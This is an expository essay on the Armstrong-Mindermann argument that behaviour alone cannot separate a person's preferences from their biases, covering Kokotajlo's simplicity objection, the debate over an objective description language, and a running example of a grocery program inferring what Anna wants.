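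Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's essay when it reappeared in a 2018 series on value learning, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to arbitrary regularisation techniques, the penalties engineers use to keep a machine learning model simple. He still considers the argument suggestive for those techniques.

### Why the intended pair is probably longer

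Propositions 7 and 8 leave open the hopeful possibility that the intended pair is itself the shortest compatible pair, with the degenerate ones only slightly longer. Conjecture 9 is that, in a reasonable language, the intended pair's complexity is not close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann do not try to prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable account of a person", and such a definition would probably already solve the problem. They offer three arguments instead.

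First, human bias is intricate. Anchoring, for example, is the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. An adequate planner has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies from person to person. Any pair of planner and reward function also implies a regret for every situation, which is the gap between what the person achieves and what a perfect planner would achieve with the same reward function. This gap is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and the same at every step for the anti-greedy pair, but for the intended pair it is a long, irregular list of numbers. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people underestimate this complexity because they find social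 skills and judging one another easy, though both are very hard to write down as a program.

That argument shows that the intended pair is complex, but a human policy is complex too, and each degenerate pair contains all of it. The question is whether the intended pair needs information that the policy lacks. In their second argument, Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Even the order of questions in a survey can change how people describe their own values. If two observers who know everything about Anna's behaviour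 can still disagree about which of her choices are mistakes, her policy does not determine the answer, and a description of either verdict has to include information about the observer.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it leaves open how much extra information is needed. Two observers might differ over only a few details, and then little would need to be added.

The third argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring what people want from how they behave. Economists came closest with revealed preference, which treats whatever people choose as what they want, but it implies that anyone who fails at something achievable wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record indicative but not a proof.

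The version they submitted to NeurIPS stated the claim as a formal assumption about how much information the intended pair adds to the policy. The same reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, then found their written explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. Critics have since argued that the intended pair could be the shortest way of generating the policy. If they are right, a simplicity prior may rank the intended pair first, but by Propositions 7 and 8 the degenerate and negated pairs are still within c bits of it.

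### Biases and preferences contain more information than behaviour

Armstrong later restated the conjecture more simply, saying that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behaviour does, so no one can deduce them from behaviour alone. He illustrates this in *toy model of preference bias and extra information* with a bidder for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is the best strategy. The bidder values one kind of chocolate at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale the announcer mentions either 60 or 0, which moves the bid up or down by €10, and then describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour".

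| Number mentioned | Chocolate | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Milk ("sweet") | €50 |
| 0 | Milk ("sweet") | €30 |
| 60 | Dark ("sour") | €40 |
| 0 | Dark ("sour") | €20 |

Armstrong lists six combinations of preferences and biases that produce exactly these bids. The obvious reading is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and suffers from anchoring. The bidder may instead enjoy naming prices close to a number heard recently, and get €10 worth of satisfaction from it. Or the bidder may prefer dark chocolate, while the pleasant sound of "sweet" adds €10 to one bid and the unpleasant sound of "sour" takes €10 off the other. That effect of the words could be either a mistake or a real part of the enjoyment.

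| Prefers | Effect of the number | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

Someone who knows the bids completely still needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6, further bits to say which combination is right.

Another experiment could let the bidder choose the number. A bidder who enjoys matching the number would choose 0, so as to be content with a low price, while one who knows about anchoring and wants to avoid it would choose their own valuation. Armstrong replies that an observer could explain the second choice too by adding another enjoyment, that of naming one's true valuation when asked. This looks contrived only to people who already assume that bidders care about money in the ordinary way and that the announced number is irrelevant. He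 compares this reaction to the feeling that the god Thor is a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, although a program for Thor would be far longer. He expects that, without those assumptions, the model of a fully rational bidder with odd tastes would be the shorter one as the number of situations grows. This expectation depends on Conjecture 9 and is no more certain than that conjecture.

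The count of 2.6 bits also assumes that the six combinations have labels of equal length. A language could give one of them a one-bit label, leaving labels of three or four bits for the other five. The count shows that something other than the bids has to identify the right combination, and a description language can do this in advance by giving that combination the short label.

### A language in which the argument fails

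Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages, because someone could design one that encodes the intended pair as the string "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long encoding. A learner using that language would infer the intended preferences at once. Armstrong and Mindermann add that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Their definition excludes the rigged language. Suppose the intended pair takes 1 bit in that language and every other pair takes at least 1,001. F₄ turns the intended pair into its negation and so adds at least 1,000 bits, so the language is not c-reasonable for any c below 1,000. More generally, if a language makes the intended pair shorter than its negation or any of the degenerate pairs by some number of bits, its F-complexity is at least that number. A language can strongly favour the intended pair only if negation,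 or one of the other simple operations, takes many bits to express.

This limits what a designer can achieve by adding psychology to a language. Suppose an ordinary language gains a short name for an accurate human planner that includes discounting and anchoring. The intended account of Anna becomes much shorter, perhaps as short as any compatible pair, and Conjecture 9 may no longer hold. But the degenerate pairs become shorter too, because a program can call the same planner, work out the policy and build the pairs from it. The basic operations this requires are still short in the language, so the degenerate pairs remain within c bits of the minimum. To separate the intended pair from them by a wide margin, the designer would also have to penalise planners that ignore their reward function or systematically work against it.

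That penalty is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about which preferences are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. The designer of the "0" language put such assumptions into the code before the learner saw any data. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity.

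A few such assumptions can be stated briefly. In a discussion below his essay, Armstrong grants that rejecting any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, and that stating that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational rules out all three degenerate pairs. But he argues that many other wrong reward functions are simpler than the right one, and that ruling them all out would amount to specifying the right one by hand.

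Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, take the result to mean that a method must either assume how people's rewards lead to their behaviour or learn this from cases where the rewards are already known. They do the second, training a network on behaviour labelled with the true rewards. The labels add information that no amount of unlabelled behaviour contains, but the method works only if the people in the training examples act on their wants, and make mistakes, in the same way as the people whose wants the network later infers.

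## The view that simplicity may suffice after all

AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann that absurd accounts of a person can be almost as short as the shortest one, but he disputes their reasons for thinking that the reasonable account is longer. If the reasonable account is the shortest, a learner that prefers short descriptions will rank it first without added assumptions about human psychology.

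### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Kokotajlo calls his alternative to Conjecture 9 the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that the intended pair (p, R) is the simplest way to generate the person's policy, so that for every other compatible pair (p′, R′)

K(p, R) ≤ K(p′, R′)

He doesn't claim that this is true, and suspects that it isn't. His claim is that nothing Armstrong and Mindermann prove rules it out.

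Each degenerate pair contains the policy, so a short program for the pair needs a short program for the policy. Under the hypothesis, the shortest program for the policy computes it from the intended planner and reward. Each degenerate pair is then the intended pair plus some extra code. Proposition 7 limits this extra code to c bits, and Kokotajlo's argument requires only that there be some. The negated pair likewise adds two minus signs. A search that tried programs in order of length would therefore reach the intended pair before any of these alternatives.

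### From more information to more complexity

Armstrong and Mindermann's first argument for Conjecture 9 is that human bias is intricate. Kokotajlo replies that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate an equally complex policy. The laws of physics might fill a page of code, but they could still be the shortest explanation of what physicists observe.

He objects most to the second argument, that the pair is more complex than the policy because it contains more information. Every method of generating a policy contains information that the policy lacks, because other methods would have produced the same policy. If that were enough to make a method more complex than its output, even the shortest program for a policy would be more complex than the policy. But a policy's complexity is defined as the length of that program.

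A small example helps to test the step. Suppose each of Anna's decisions depends on three whole numbers from 0 to 99: the pleasure P that the cake would bring, the regret G on the following day, and the number of days t until the lunch. There are a million situations, so a plain list of her choices takes a million bits. If she discounts the future with k = 2, as in the diet account, she picks cake whenever

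P/(1 + 2t) > G/(1 + 2(t + 1))

One line of code can produce the whole list from this formula. The formula also gives the intended pair, in which Anna's reward is P − G and the discounting is her planner's bias. The list alone doesn't reveal this pair, because an indifferent planner would produce the same list. The pair therefore contains more information than the list, but its description is only about as long as the shortest description of the list.

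Armstrong answers that a program for the policy has one output while a program for the pair has two, and that the simplest program for the policy need not compute two separate parts and combine them. In the example, a programmer could test whether P(3 + 2t) > G(1 + 2t), which gives the same choices without distinguishing what Anna wants from her mistakes. But it takes only a few more bits to specify that P and G measure what Anna wants and that the terms in t are a bias.

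The extra length could also be large. Suppose people judge Anna's lapses one at a time, calling some of them weakness and others treats she really wanted, and their verdicts on 500 lapses follow no rule. Any description of the intended pair must then include those verdicts, which adds about 500 bits. Armstrong compares this to two compressed files, one that unpacks to a picture and another that unpacks to the same picture plus another large one. The second file has to be bigger if the two pictures are at least partly independent.

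The chain rule, a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, identifies what the two are disagreeing about. Because a pair determines its policy, the rule gives, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*)

where π* is the shortest program for the policy, and the last term is the number of further bits needed to describe the pair to someone who already has that program. Kokotajlo is right that this term can be tiny even when the policy leaves the pair undetermined. Armstrong is right that if people's verdicts are largely independent of the behaviour, the term is large and the hypothesis is false. Kokotajlo replies that assuming such independence begs the question. Armstrong grants that a simple route from policy to biases might exist, but counts it as evidence against one that nobody has found it.

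That evidence, which is also their third argument, is weaker than it looks. If the hypothesis is true, a rule for inferring preferences can be stated in one sentence: find the shortest program for everything the person would do, and extract the planner and reward from it. Nobody has tried this, because no one has a person's whole policy and no general method can find shortest programs. Thousands of years of failure to find a usable rule are therefore little evidence against the existence of this one.

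A reader of Armstrong's later restatement, *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, raised a similar objection, pointing out that human behaviour also contains a great deal of information. Armstrong answered that "people are fully rational and always do what they want" explains all behaviour and is strictly simpler than any account that includes biases. But that sentence explains nothing until someone adds a list of what people want in every situation, which is as complex as the policy. If the shortest way to specify that list involves describing the biases, the fully rational account is no shorter than one that includes them.

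### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo also argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, by applying laws L to initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. The same tricks work on L and C.

| | A person | A universe |
|---|---|---|
| What the pair has to produce | The policy π | The history E |
| The intended pair | Planner and reward | Laws and initial conditions |
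| All the content in the first half | A planner that always returns π, with zero reward | Laws that dictate E, with empty initial conditions |
| All the content in the second half | A greedy planner, with a reward for following π | Laws that do nothing, with initial conditions that list E |

The three arguments for Conjecture 9 also carry over to physics. The true laws and conditions are complicated, they contain information that the history lacks, and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing. By the same reasoning, favoring simplicity would not be enough to find the laws of physics. Kokotajlo grants that this controversial conclusion may be true, but predicts that the argument wouldn't impress most philosophers of science, even those who agree with the conclusion.

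Armstrong argued that physicists never need to choose between theories that make the same predictions. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Under laws that just dictate E, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so a physicist would conclude that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless.

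Rohin Shah accepts much of the parallel. He doubts that a learner choosing laws and conditions only by length and fit would find laws that answer such questions correctly. If it did, he would take this as a sign that physics runs on simple dynamics that stay the same whatever the starting point. But he "would be astonished" if people's behaviour were driven by a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise.

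Another commenter gave a more specific reason for treating the two cases differently. Each state of the universe leads to the next, so a history contains countless examples of the laws at work, and a short law saves bits at every moment. A learner sees only one policy from a person's planner and never sees the reward that went into it. A planner used on a single reward may not be worth describing separately.

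Shah adds that if N ways of dividing up a policy are about equally complex, the chance that the right one is also the simplest is roughly 1/N, or almost zero. Kokotajlo answers that adding a pointless twist to a good theory makes it slightly more complex, so a search for the shortest theory finds the original first. This reply works against rivals made by modifying the intended pair, such as its negation, but not against those that generate the behaviour another way, such as a direct description of the brain's machinery.

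Armstrong thinks the negated pair is enough to show that simplicity can't single out the intended pair, because the two are almost equally complex. Kokotajlo objects that if changes that cancel out made simplicity fail here, they would make it fail everywhere, including in physics. Armstrong takes simplicity's success elsewhere as confirmation that preferences are different. They do differ in one respect. Changes that cancel out don't affect a physicist's answers, but a program that acts on the negated reward function would buy Anna the opposite of what she wants.

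Armstrong also suspects that the intended pair seems simple to people only because they can't switch off their theory of mind, the ability to read wants and beliefs into behaviour, which is hard to write as code. Kokotajlo agrees that the pair is complex without theory of mind, but again asks whether it is more complex than the shortest way of producing the policy.

### Kokotajlo's own doubts

Kokotajlo suspects that the hypothesis is false partly because of the prior. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program counts as simple even if it simulates an entire universe. Suppose a universe with simple laws gives rise to intelligent beings who simulate ours and write out one person's policy in flaming letters. The program "run this universe until the flaming letters appear, then copy them" might be a very short description of that person. Beings who expected someone to use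 such a prior could influence the result by choosing what to write. Kokotajlo thinks a prior that penalises running time might be better suited to finite minds, but he isn't sure, and Shah feels little better about that prior than about the original.

His other doubt is closer to Shah's. He expects a mature science of the brain to describe behaviour with new concepts, and he expects the shortest description to have many parts, none of them labelled planner or reward. People would then have to argue about which parts an AI should serve and which it should improve on, and their answers might depend on their philosophical views about rationality. Armstrong goes further and says that the division between planner and reward is a stance observers take for their own purposes, not a natural fact about the world.

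Some neuroscientists, including Hayden and Niv (2021) in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, challenge the common hypothesis that certain neurons or brain regions exist to encode value. If the brain has no value signal, the shortest program for a person's behaviour is less likely to contain a reward function that a learner could extract.

Kokotajlo offers one case in which simplicity seems to work. Someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective causes. An observer can assume the person's motive is charitable and add a special excuse for each fact, or can suppose that the person wants to appear caring. Many people would choose the second explanation because it is simpler. But the observer compares only two familiar human motives and never considers an indifferent planner or a negated reward, so the case gives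 little support to an unrestricted simplicity prior.

### Alice's two algorithms

An agent's internal structure might reveal the division even if its behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with a poker hand, based on an example that *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* credits to Xavier O'Rourke. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently. Alice can call or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by losing.

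| | Alice thinks she has the better hand | Alice thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| She wants money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

Alice's call in a poker game fits two opposite motives. Asking her may not help, since people have good reasons to lie about both attraction and poker strategy.

Now suppose an observer can read Alice's algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she appears to want money. If it instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she appears to want Bob.

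This reading relies on the names of the variables. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong considers a component whose output depends on how confident Bob looks. An observer might label it an estimate of Bob's hand and conclude that Alice folds to save money. But if Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, she takes his confidence as a sign of weak cards, and the same fold is meant to lose. Armstrong suggests that further evidence could settle which label is right, such as whether the component learns to expect a strong hand from the same behaviour after Bob has revealed one, or whether its output also rises when Alice's own cards improve. He thinks that when an algorithm is detailed enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few readings of its parts will make sense.

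Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, offered two monkeys pairs of juices over 241 sessions. When the offers came one after the other, the monkeys favoured the second. They might have valued a juice more when it came second, or valued it equally and made a mistake when comparing. Choices alone could not separate these explanations. In recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, cells labelled "offer value" showed no trace of the bias, which appeared only at the comparison stage. Shi and colleagues concluded that the bias reduced the value the monkeys obtained. The result shows how neural recordings can separate a taste from a mistake, but it depends on the label "offer value". Researchers assign such labels by matching a cell's firing to values inferred from choices, and Hayden and Niv dispute that this kind of match shows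 what the cells are for.

The same problem applies to reward functions. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it represents. On that view, the intended pair and its negation might be two ways of writing the same preferences, one in which high numbers are good and one in which low numbers are. A program that maximises whatever number it finds would still need someone to tell it which convention was in use.

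### How large a lead the hypothesis could give

Nobody in the exchange disputes Propositions 7 and 8, so even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis were true, the negated pair and the three degenerate ones would be at most c bits longer than the intended pair. In a language where c is 3, each of these four rivals gets at least an eighth of the intended pair's weight, so a learner could give the intended pair a probability of at most two thirds. If c is 20, the intended pair could be about a million times as probable as each rival, or only equally probable. Simplicity suffices in practice only if the intended pair is shorter by a useful margin, which the hypothesis doesn't guarantee.

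Kokotajlo has shown that Armstrong and Mindermann's three arguments don't establish Conjecture 9. He hasn't given a reason to believe the opposite, and doesn't claim to have one. Shah and Armstrong doubt that people contain anything like a reward function, and their doubts make the conjecture more likely than not. But these are judgements about how brains work, and no one has measured how many bits the intended pair adds to a person's behaviour.

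## Whether one description language is better than the rest

If one description language were objectively right, a designer could use it and accept whatever it implied about Anna. The search for such a language matters because the invariance theorem guarantees less agreement than it seems to. Sterkenburg points out that two universal machines can satisfy the theorem and still make quite different predictions. The t-th roots of the probabilities they give to a sequence of length t do converge, but this is weak agreement. If one machine gives a sequence of length 100 a thousand times the probability the other does, the hundredth roots differ by only 7 per cent. Neth adds that unless someone can say why a "natural" machine is better than a "gruesome" one, Solomonoff's framework gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros.

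Some attempts to find the right language use only facts about how machines relate to one another. Others use physics, the properties that things really share, or the way people understand each other.

### Letting the machines rank one another

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* starts from an ordinary machine, U_nice, and a string s of a million coin tosses. U_nice almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, U_bad, outputs s if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with 1, U_bad runs the rest of it on U_nice. U_bad is universal too, but it gives s a probability of at least one half.

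U_bad looks contrived, and Müller proposes a way to measure how contrived a machine is. U_bad can imitate U_nice after reading one bit, but U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad, because those bits must specify s. Perhaps unnatural machines are, in general, the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

To apply the idea to all machines at once, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine C. Once C has read a bit b, it treats the rest of its input as some machine D would, so that C(bx) = D(x) for every x. The walk then moves from C to D. At least one of the two possible next machines is universal. If both are, a coin toss decides between them, and otherwise the walk takes the universal one. If the walk settled down, each machine would have a fixed long-run share of the steps, with

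share of D = sum over C of (share of C) × (chance of moving from C to D)

Such a set of shares is a stationary distribution, and it could serve as a prior over machines. Averaging the probabilities that the machines assign to each string, weighted by these shares, would give every string a probability that didn't depend on any single machine.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists over all universal machines. The proof constructs an infinite series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, .... M_i reads i random bits. If they are all zeros, it hands over to an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into M_(i+1). The chance of staying in the series is 1/2 at the first machine, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never coming back, and the long-run share of every machine is zero.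 Müller compares the series to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

A second proof explains the failure better. Suppose a computable rule relabels output strings one for one, such as by swapping every 0 with a 1, and we apply it to the output of every machine. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so the walk must give a string and its relabelled version the same probability. But different relabellings can turn any string into infinitely many others, which cannot all have the same positive probability because the total would exceed 1.

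Restricted classes of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, the designer picks a reset word and a universal machine, and every machine in the class starts behaving like that universal machine whenever the word appears in its input. With a ten-bit reset word, the walk returns to the chosen machine often enough to give it a probability of at least 1/1,024. The class contains infinitely many machines, and averaging over them removes some of their individual quirks. But the designer still chose the word and the machine, and Müller shows that relabelling the outputs of any class that works produces another that works equally well, so no class is uniquely natural.

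The same symmetry affects preferences directly. Suppose the strings describe planner-reward pairs, and the relabelling swaps each pair with its negation. If a class has a stationary distribution and is unchanged by this swap, each pair gets exactly the same probability as its negation, so the account of Anna's diet is no more probable than its negation.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail, because someone always has to decide which strings stand for which things. This is a theorem for the random walk but only an argument for other methods, though a strong one, since any method that ignores what the strings mean has the same symmetry.

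### Short translators in both directions

A more modest proposal only tries to exclude bad machines. A designer could fix a reference machine U and accept another machine V only if each can run the other's programs with a short translator. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses this requirement, part of which goes back to Hutter's earlier work. The requirement rules out U_bad, because U_nice needs a million-bit translator to run U_bad's programs. If both translators have at most d bits, switching from U to V changes the difference in length between two accounts by at most 2d bits.

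Leike and Hutter object that requiring short translators to and from U just moves the choice to U. Someone who began with U_bad could require short translators to and from it, and would then reject U_nice.

Even with a sensible U, machines with serious faults can meet the demand. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff prior over environments and takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward. They construct a "dogmatic" prior around an arbitrary computable policy π. This prior gives much of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π and gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. The agent then follows π as long as it expects doing so to earn more than some small reward ε. While it follows π, it can't find out whether deviating would really end its reward, because environments with and without this penalty look the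 same.

The machine behind this prior can run U's programs with a translator of about log₂(1/ε) bits, or about ten bits when ε is 0.001. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe U, π and ε, so it is also short if π is simple, such as "do nothing". A limit of a few hundred bits on each translator might well allow this machine.

An even shorter example for preferences uses a machine S that runs U's programs and then replaces each planner-reward pair in the output with its negation. The translators between U and S need only a few bits to specify this change. But the diet account is exactly as long on S as its negation is on U, and vice versa. Whichever of the two is shorter on U is therefore longer on S by the same number of bits, and comparing translator lengths cannot show which machine is the right one.

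### Averaging over every machine

If no machine deserves to be singled out, a learner might use all of them. Young gives every universal machine U a weight H(U) and predicts with the weighted average

P_H(x) = sum over U of H(U) × P_U(x)

where P_U is the Solomonoff prior of U. One might expect the average to be more neutral than its parts, but Young proves that it isn't. The averages that different weights produce are exactly the Solomonoff priors of single machines.

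One half of the proof is fairly direct. A Solomonoff prior is already a mixture that gives some weight to every process that a program can approximate from below. A mixture of such mixtures does so too, so it is the Solomonoff prior of some machine. For the other half, take any Solomonoff prior ξ and any average c. Since ξ gives weight to everything, it gives some to c. Remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale what is left, and the result is another Solomonoff prior, ξ′. Then

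ξ = (1 − δ)ξ′ + δc

Both ξ′ and c are mixtures of the allowed kind, so the right-hand side is an average over machines and equals the prior we started with.

Including other machines in the average doesn't change the result, as long as every universal machine has positive weight. Choosing the weights H is therefore equivalent to choosing a description language. Updating the weights on data, by multiplying each H(U) by P_U(x), helps forecast Anna's lunches, but it can't decide between two accounts that predict the same lunches.

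### Agreeing on a machine

Researchers could also settle on one machine. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) suggest that everyone adopt a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The machine could be one that is easy to build from basic physics, and its designers could tune it to keep the constants in the standard theorems small.

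The learner's other knowledge goes into a separate store that the machine can read. The store can hold interpreters for other languages, so using a different machine adds only the length of a pointer to its interpreter. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with *Hamlet*. A reader with no other resources needs the full text, but one who knows where to find a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, which they measure by the length of the shortest pointer from what the learner already has. They do so partly because any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, since there is always a code that gives the most likely strings the shortest names.

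Two researchers who adopt such a convention will agree, at least in principle, on how long an account of Anna is, and can check each other's estimates. The convention also stops a designer from picking a machine after seeing which answer it gives. But agreement makes a convention correct only when the point is to coordinate, as with driving on the left. Computer scientists could have agreed on S instead, and Anna would still want the same things.

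Ebtekar and colleagues support their convention with a proof that a rival predictor can beat theirs substantially only if the rival's code contains information about the data that the store lacks. This is a good reason for a forecaster to use their method, but the result, like Solomonoff's error bound, concerns only predictions.

The store may affect the inferred preferences more than the machine does. If it contains psychology textbooks and novels, the diet account needs only a short pointer. But choosing the store's contents means choosing what the learner should know, so the search for a better language again depends on facts about the world and about people.

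### Physics as the reference machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes using the universe itself. On this definition, the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that can emit it:

C(x) = min { volume(M) : M emits x }

A device's prior probability falls exponentially with its volume. Other versions of the measure use energy or action (energy multiplied by time) instead. Physical law determines which devices are possible, so no programmer has to choose a machine.

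Someone still has to specify what the device's output means. In Özkural's illustration, the device emits photons, and a sensor reads each frequency as a letter. Connecting the sensor differently would swap the letters, which is Müller's relabelling in physical form. Özkural also concedes that the universe is the lowest-level computer possible, and that science cannot yet describe it completely. Solving everyday problems would be infeasible unless the learner had a memory bank of prior information. Solomonoff had considered such an objective device and dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

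The smallest device that behaves like Anna might be a crude imitation of her brain. We couldn't tell from its volume which of its parts, if any, represents what she wants.

### Natural properties

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis adds principles to guide the interpretation because he doesn't expect behaviour alone to settle it. Two of them concern beliefs and desires. Charity requires that Karl mostly believe and want what someone with his history ought to. Rationalization requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.

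In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argues that fitting desires to behaviour isn't enough to identify them. Systematically scrambling what a sensible set of beliefs and desires is about can produce a perverse set that explains every action equally well. He therefore prefers interpretations that give desires natural contents. Natural properties mark real similarities between things. The clearest cases are the mass and charge of particles, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them from those, so green is more natural than grue. On this view, an interpreter should assume that people want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

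In Anna's case, rationalization counts against the accounts that she acts from habit and wants nothing, or that she defeats her own wishes, because neither gives her good reasons for her choices. Naturalness counts against the account that she wants exactly what she does, since she would then want cake at the counter and fruit when ordering ahead. Naturalness alone isn't enough, because wanting fruit and wanting to avoid fruit are about equally natural, so only rationalization separates the diet account from its negation. Together, the two constraints leave the diet account and rivals such as the account that she loves cake but is embarrassed in front of colleagues.

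That is an impressive result, but it depends on trade-offs Lewis doesn't specify. The diet account gives Anna a more natural desire, though it makes her less rational than the account on which she wants to do exactly what she does. Choosing between them requires deciding how much more natural the desire must be to justify attributing one lapse at the counter to her.

Critics have attacked the measure itself. Robert Williams, in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007), argues that it can reward the wrong interpretations. A definition of "cake" in terms of fundamental physics would be enormously long, so a bizarre interpretation, on which a person's words are about numbers, might be shorter than the correct one. Williams is writing about language, but the difficulty resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's, in that an absurd candidate wins because its description is shorter. Barry Taylor, in *On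 Natural Properties in Metaphysics* (1993), proposes making do with properties that are central to a given theory. If he is right, "natural" means natural relative to a theory, and a learner has to choose the theory just as it would choose a language.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Against Magnetism* (2014), disputes that Lewis let naturalness fix meanings as directly as many readers suppose. Brian Weatherson accepts much of this in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* (2013), and argues that naturalness affects what people think mainly by affecting what it is rational to think. On that reading, the constraint is already part of charity, and the interpreter prefers to attribute natural desires because reasonable people have them.

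### Theory of mind as a language

Armstrong remarks that the intended pair is simple only given human theory of mind. This suggests a language with theory of mind built in as another candidate.

Think of theory of mind as a program T that takes a policy and returns the planner and reward an ordinary observer would see in it. An upper limit on the length of the intended pair is then

K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + K(T) + a few bits

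In a language that already contains T, the middle term is almost zero. Suppose T takes 10,000 bits. A learner that studies a million people needs to write T only once, which comes to a hundredth of a bit per person.

Spreading T's length over many people doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann. Compare two hypotheses about the million people: that T is correct about each of them, or that they all act from habit and want nothing. Both contain the million policies, and both fit the behaviour perfectly. If T does nothing to shorten the policies, the first hypothesis is still almost 10,000 bits longer, however many people are added. T makes up for its own length only if it also compresses what people do, as Kokotajlo's hypothesis would imply.

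Supplying T as a routine that programs may call leaves the habit account within a few bits of the intended one, just as building in an accurate human planner does. To make a learner adopt T's output, the designer also has to reserve short names for the pairs T returns and give every other pair a long one. Armstrong's remark gives no reason to do this.

It also matters whose theory of mind the designer uses. In Joan Miller's comparison, American adults explained people's behaviour more by traits, while Hindu adults in India explained it more by circumstances. One version of T might report that Anna is weak-willed about her diet, and another that she likes cake and orders fruit because her colleagues expect it. The grocery program would buy cake only in the second case.

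### Whether the choice is a normative assumption

The table gives each approach's likely verdict on Anna, who takes cake at the counter and orders fruit ahead.

| Basis for the language | Likely verdict on Anna | What the grocery program does |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal machine chosen by agreement | Several accounts within a few bits of one another, including habit and self-defeat | Depends on details of the machine |
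| Müller's average, over a class that stays the same under negation | An exact tie between the diet account and its negation | Has no reason to prefer fruit to cake |
| Volume of the smallest device | A mechanism with no part labelled as a want | Has nothing to act on |
| Lewis's natural properties, with charity and rationalization | The diet account or a similarly reasonable rival | Probably keeps cake out of the house |
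| Theory of mind, with short names reserved for its verdicts | Whatever the chosen observers would say | Follows those observers |

The approaches that give a usable answer about which language is better all rely on assumptions about people. We should expect this, because a language can strongly favour the intended pair over its negation only if negation takes a long description in that language. Nothing about computation requires that description to be long, so a designer who makes it long is acting on a view about people.

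A language built on naturalness depends on a normative judgment, though a defender of Lewis could object that naturalness is a fact about the world. It is a fact, but it doesn't settle whether to credit people with natural desires. On Lewis's own account, that question belongs to charity, which is about what someone ought to believe and want. Theory of mind is also a matter of fact, which psychologists can study by asking people what they think Anna wants. But using it to infer her preferences requires a decision to treat ordinary observers as right about her, even where she disagrees with them.

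One could avoid that step by defining a preference as whatever people attribute to someone using their theory of mind. Armstrong's view that planner and reward are a stance observers take, and not a natural fact, lends some support to this definition. If the learner has copied the observers correctly, it then cannot be wrong about Anna's preferences. But the designer still has to decide whether a grocery program should serve preferences in that sense, and Anna might object.

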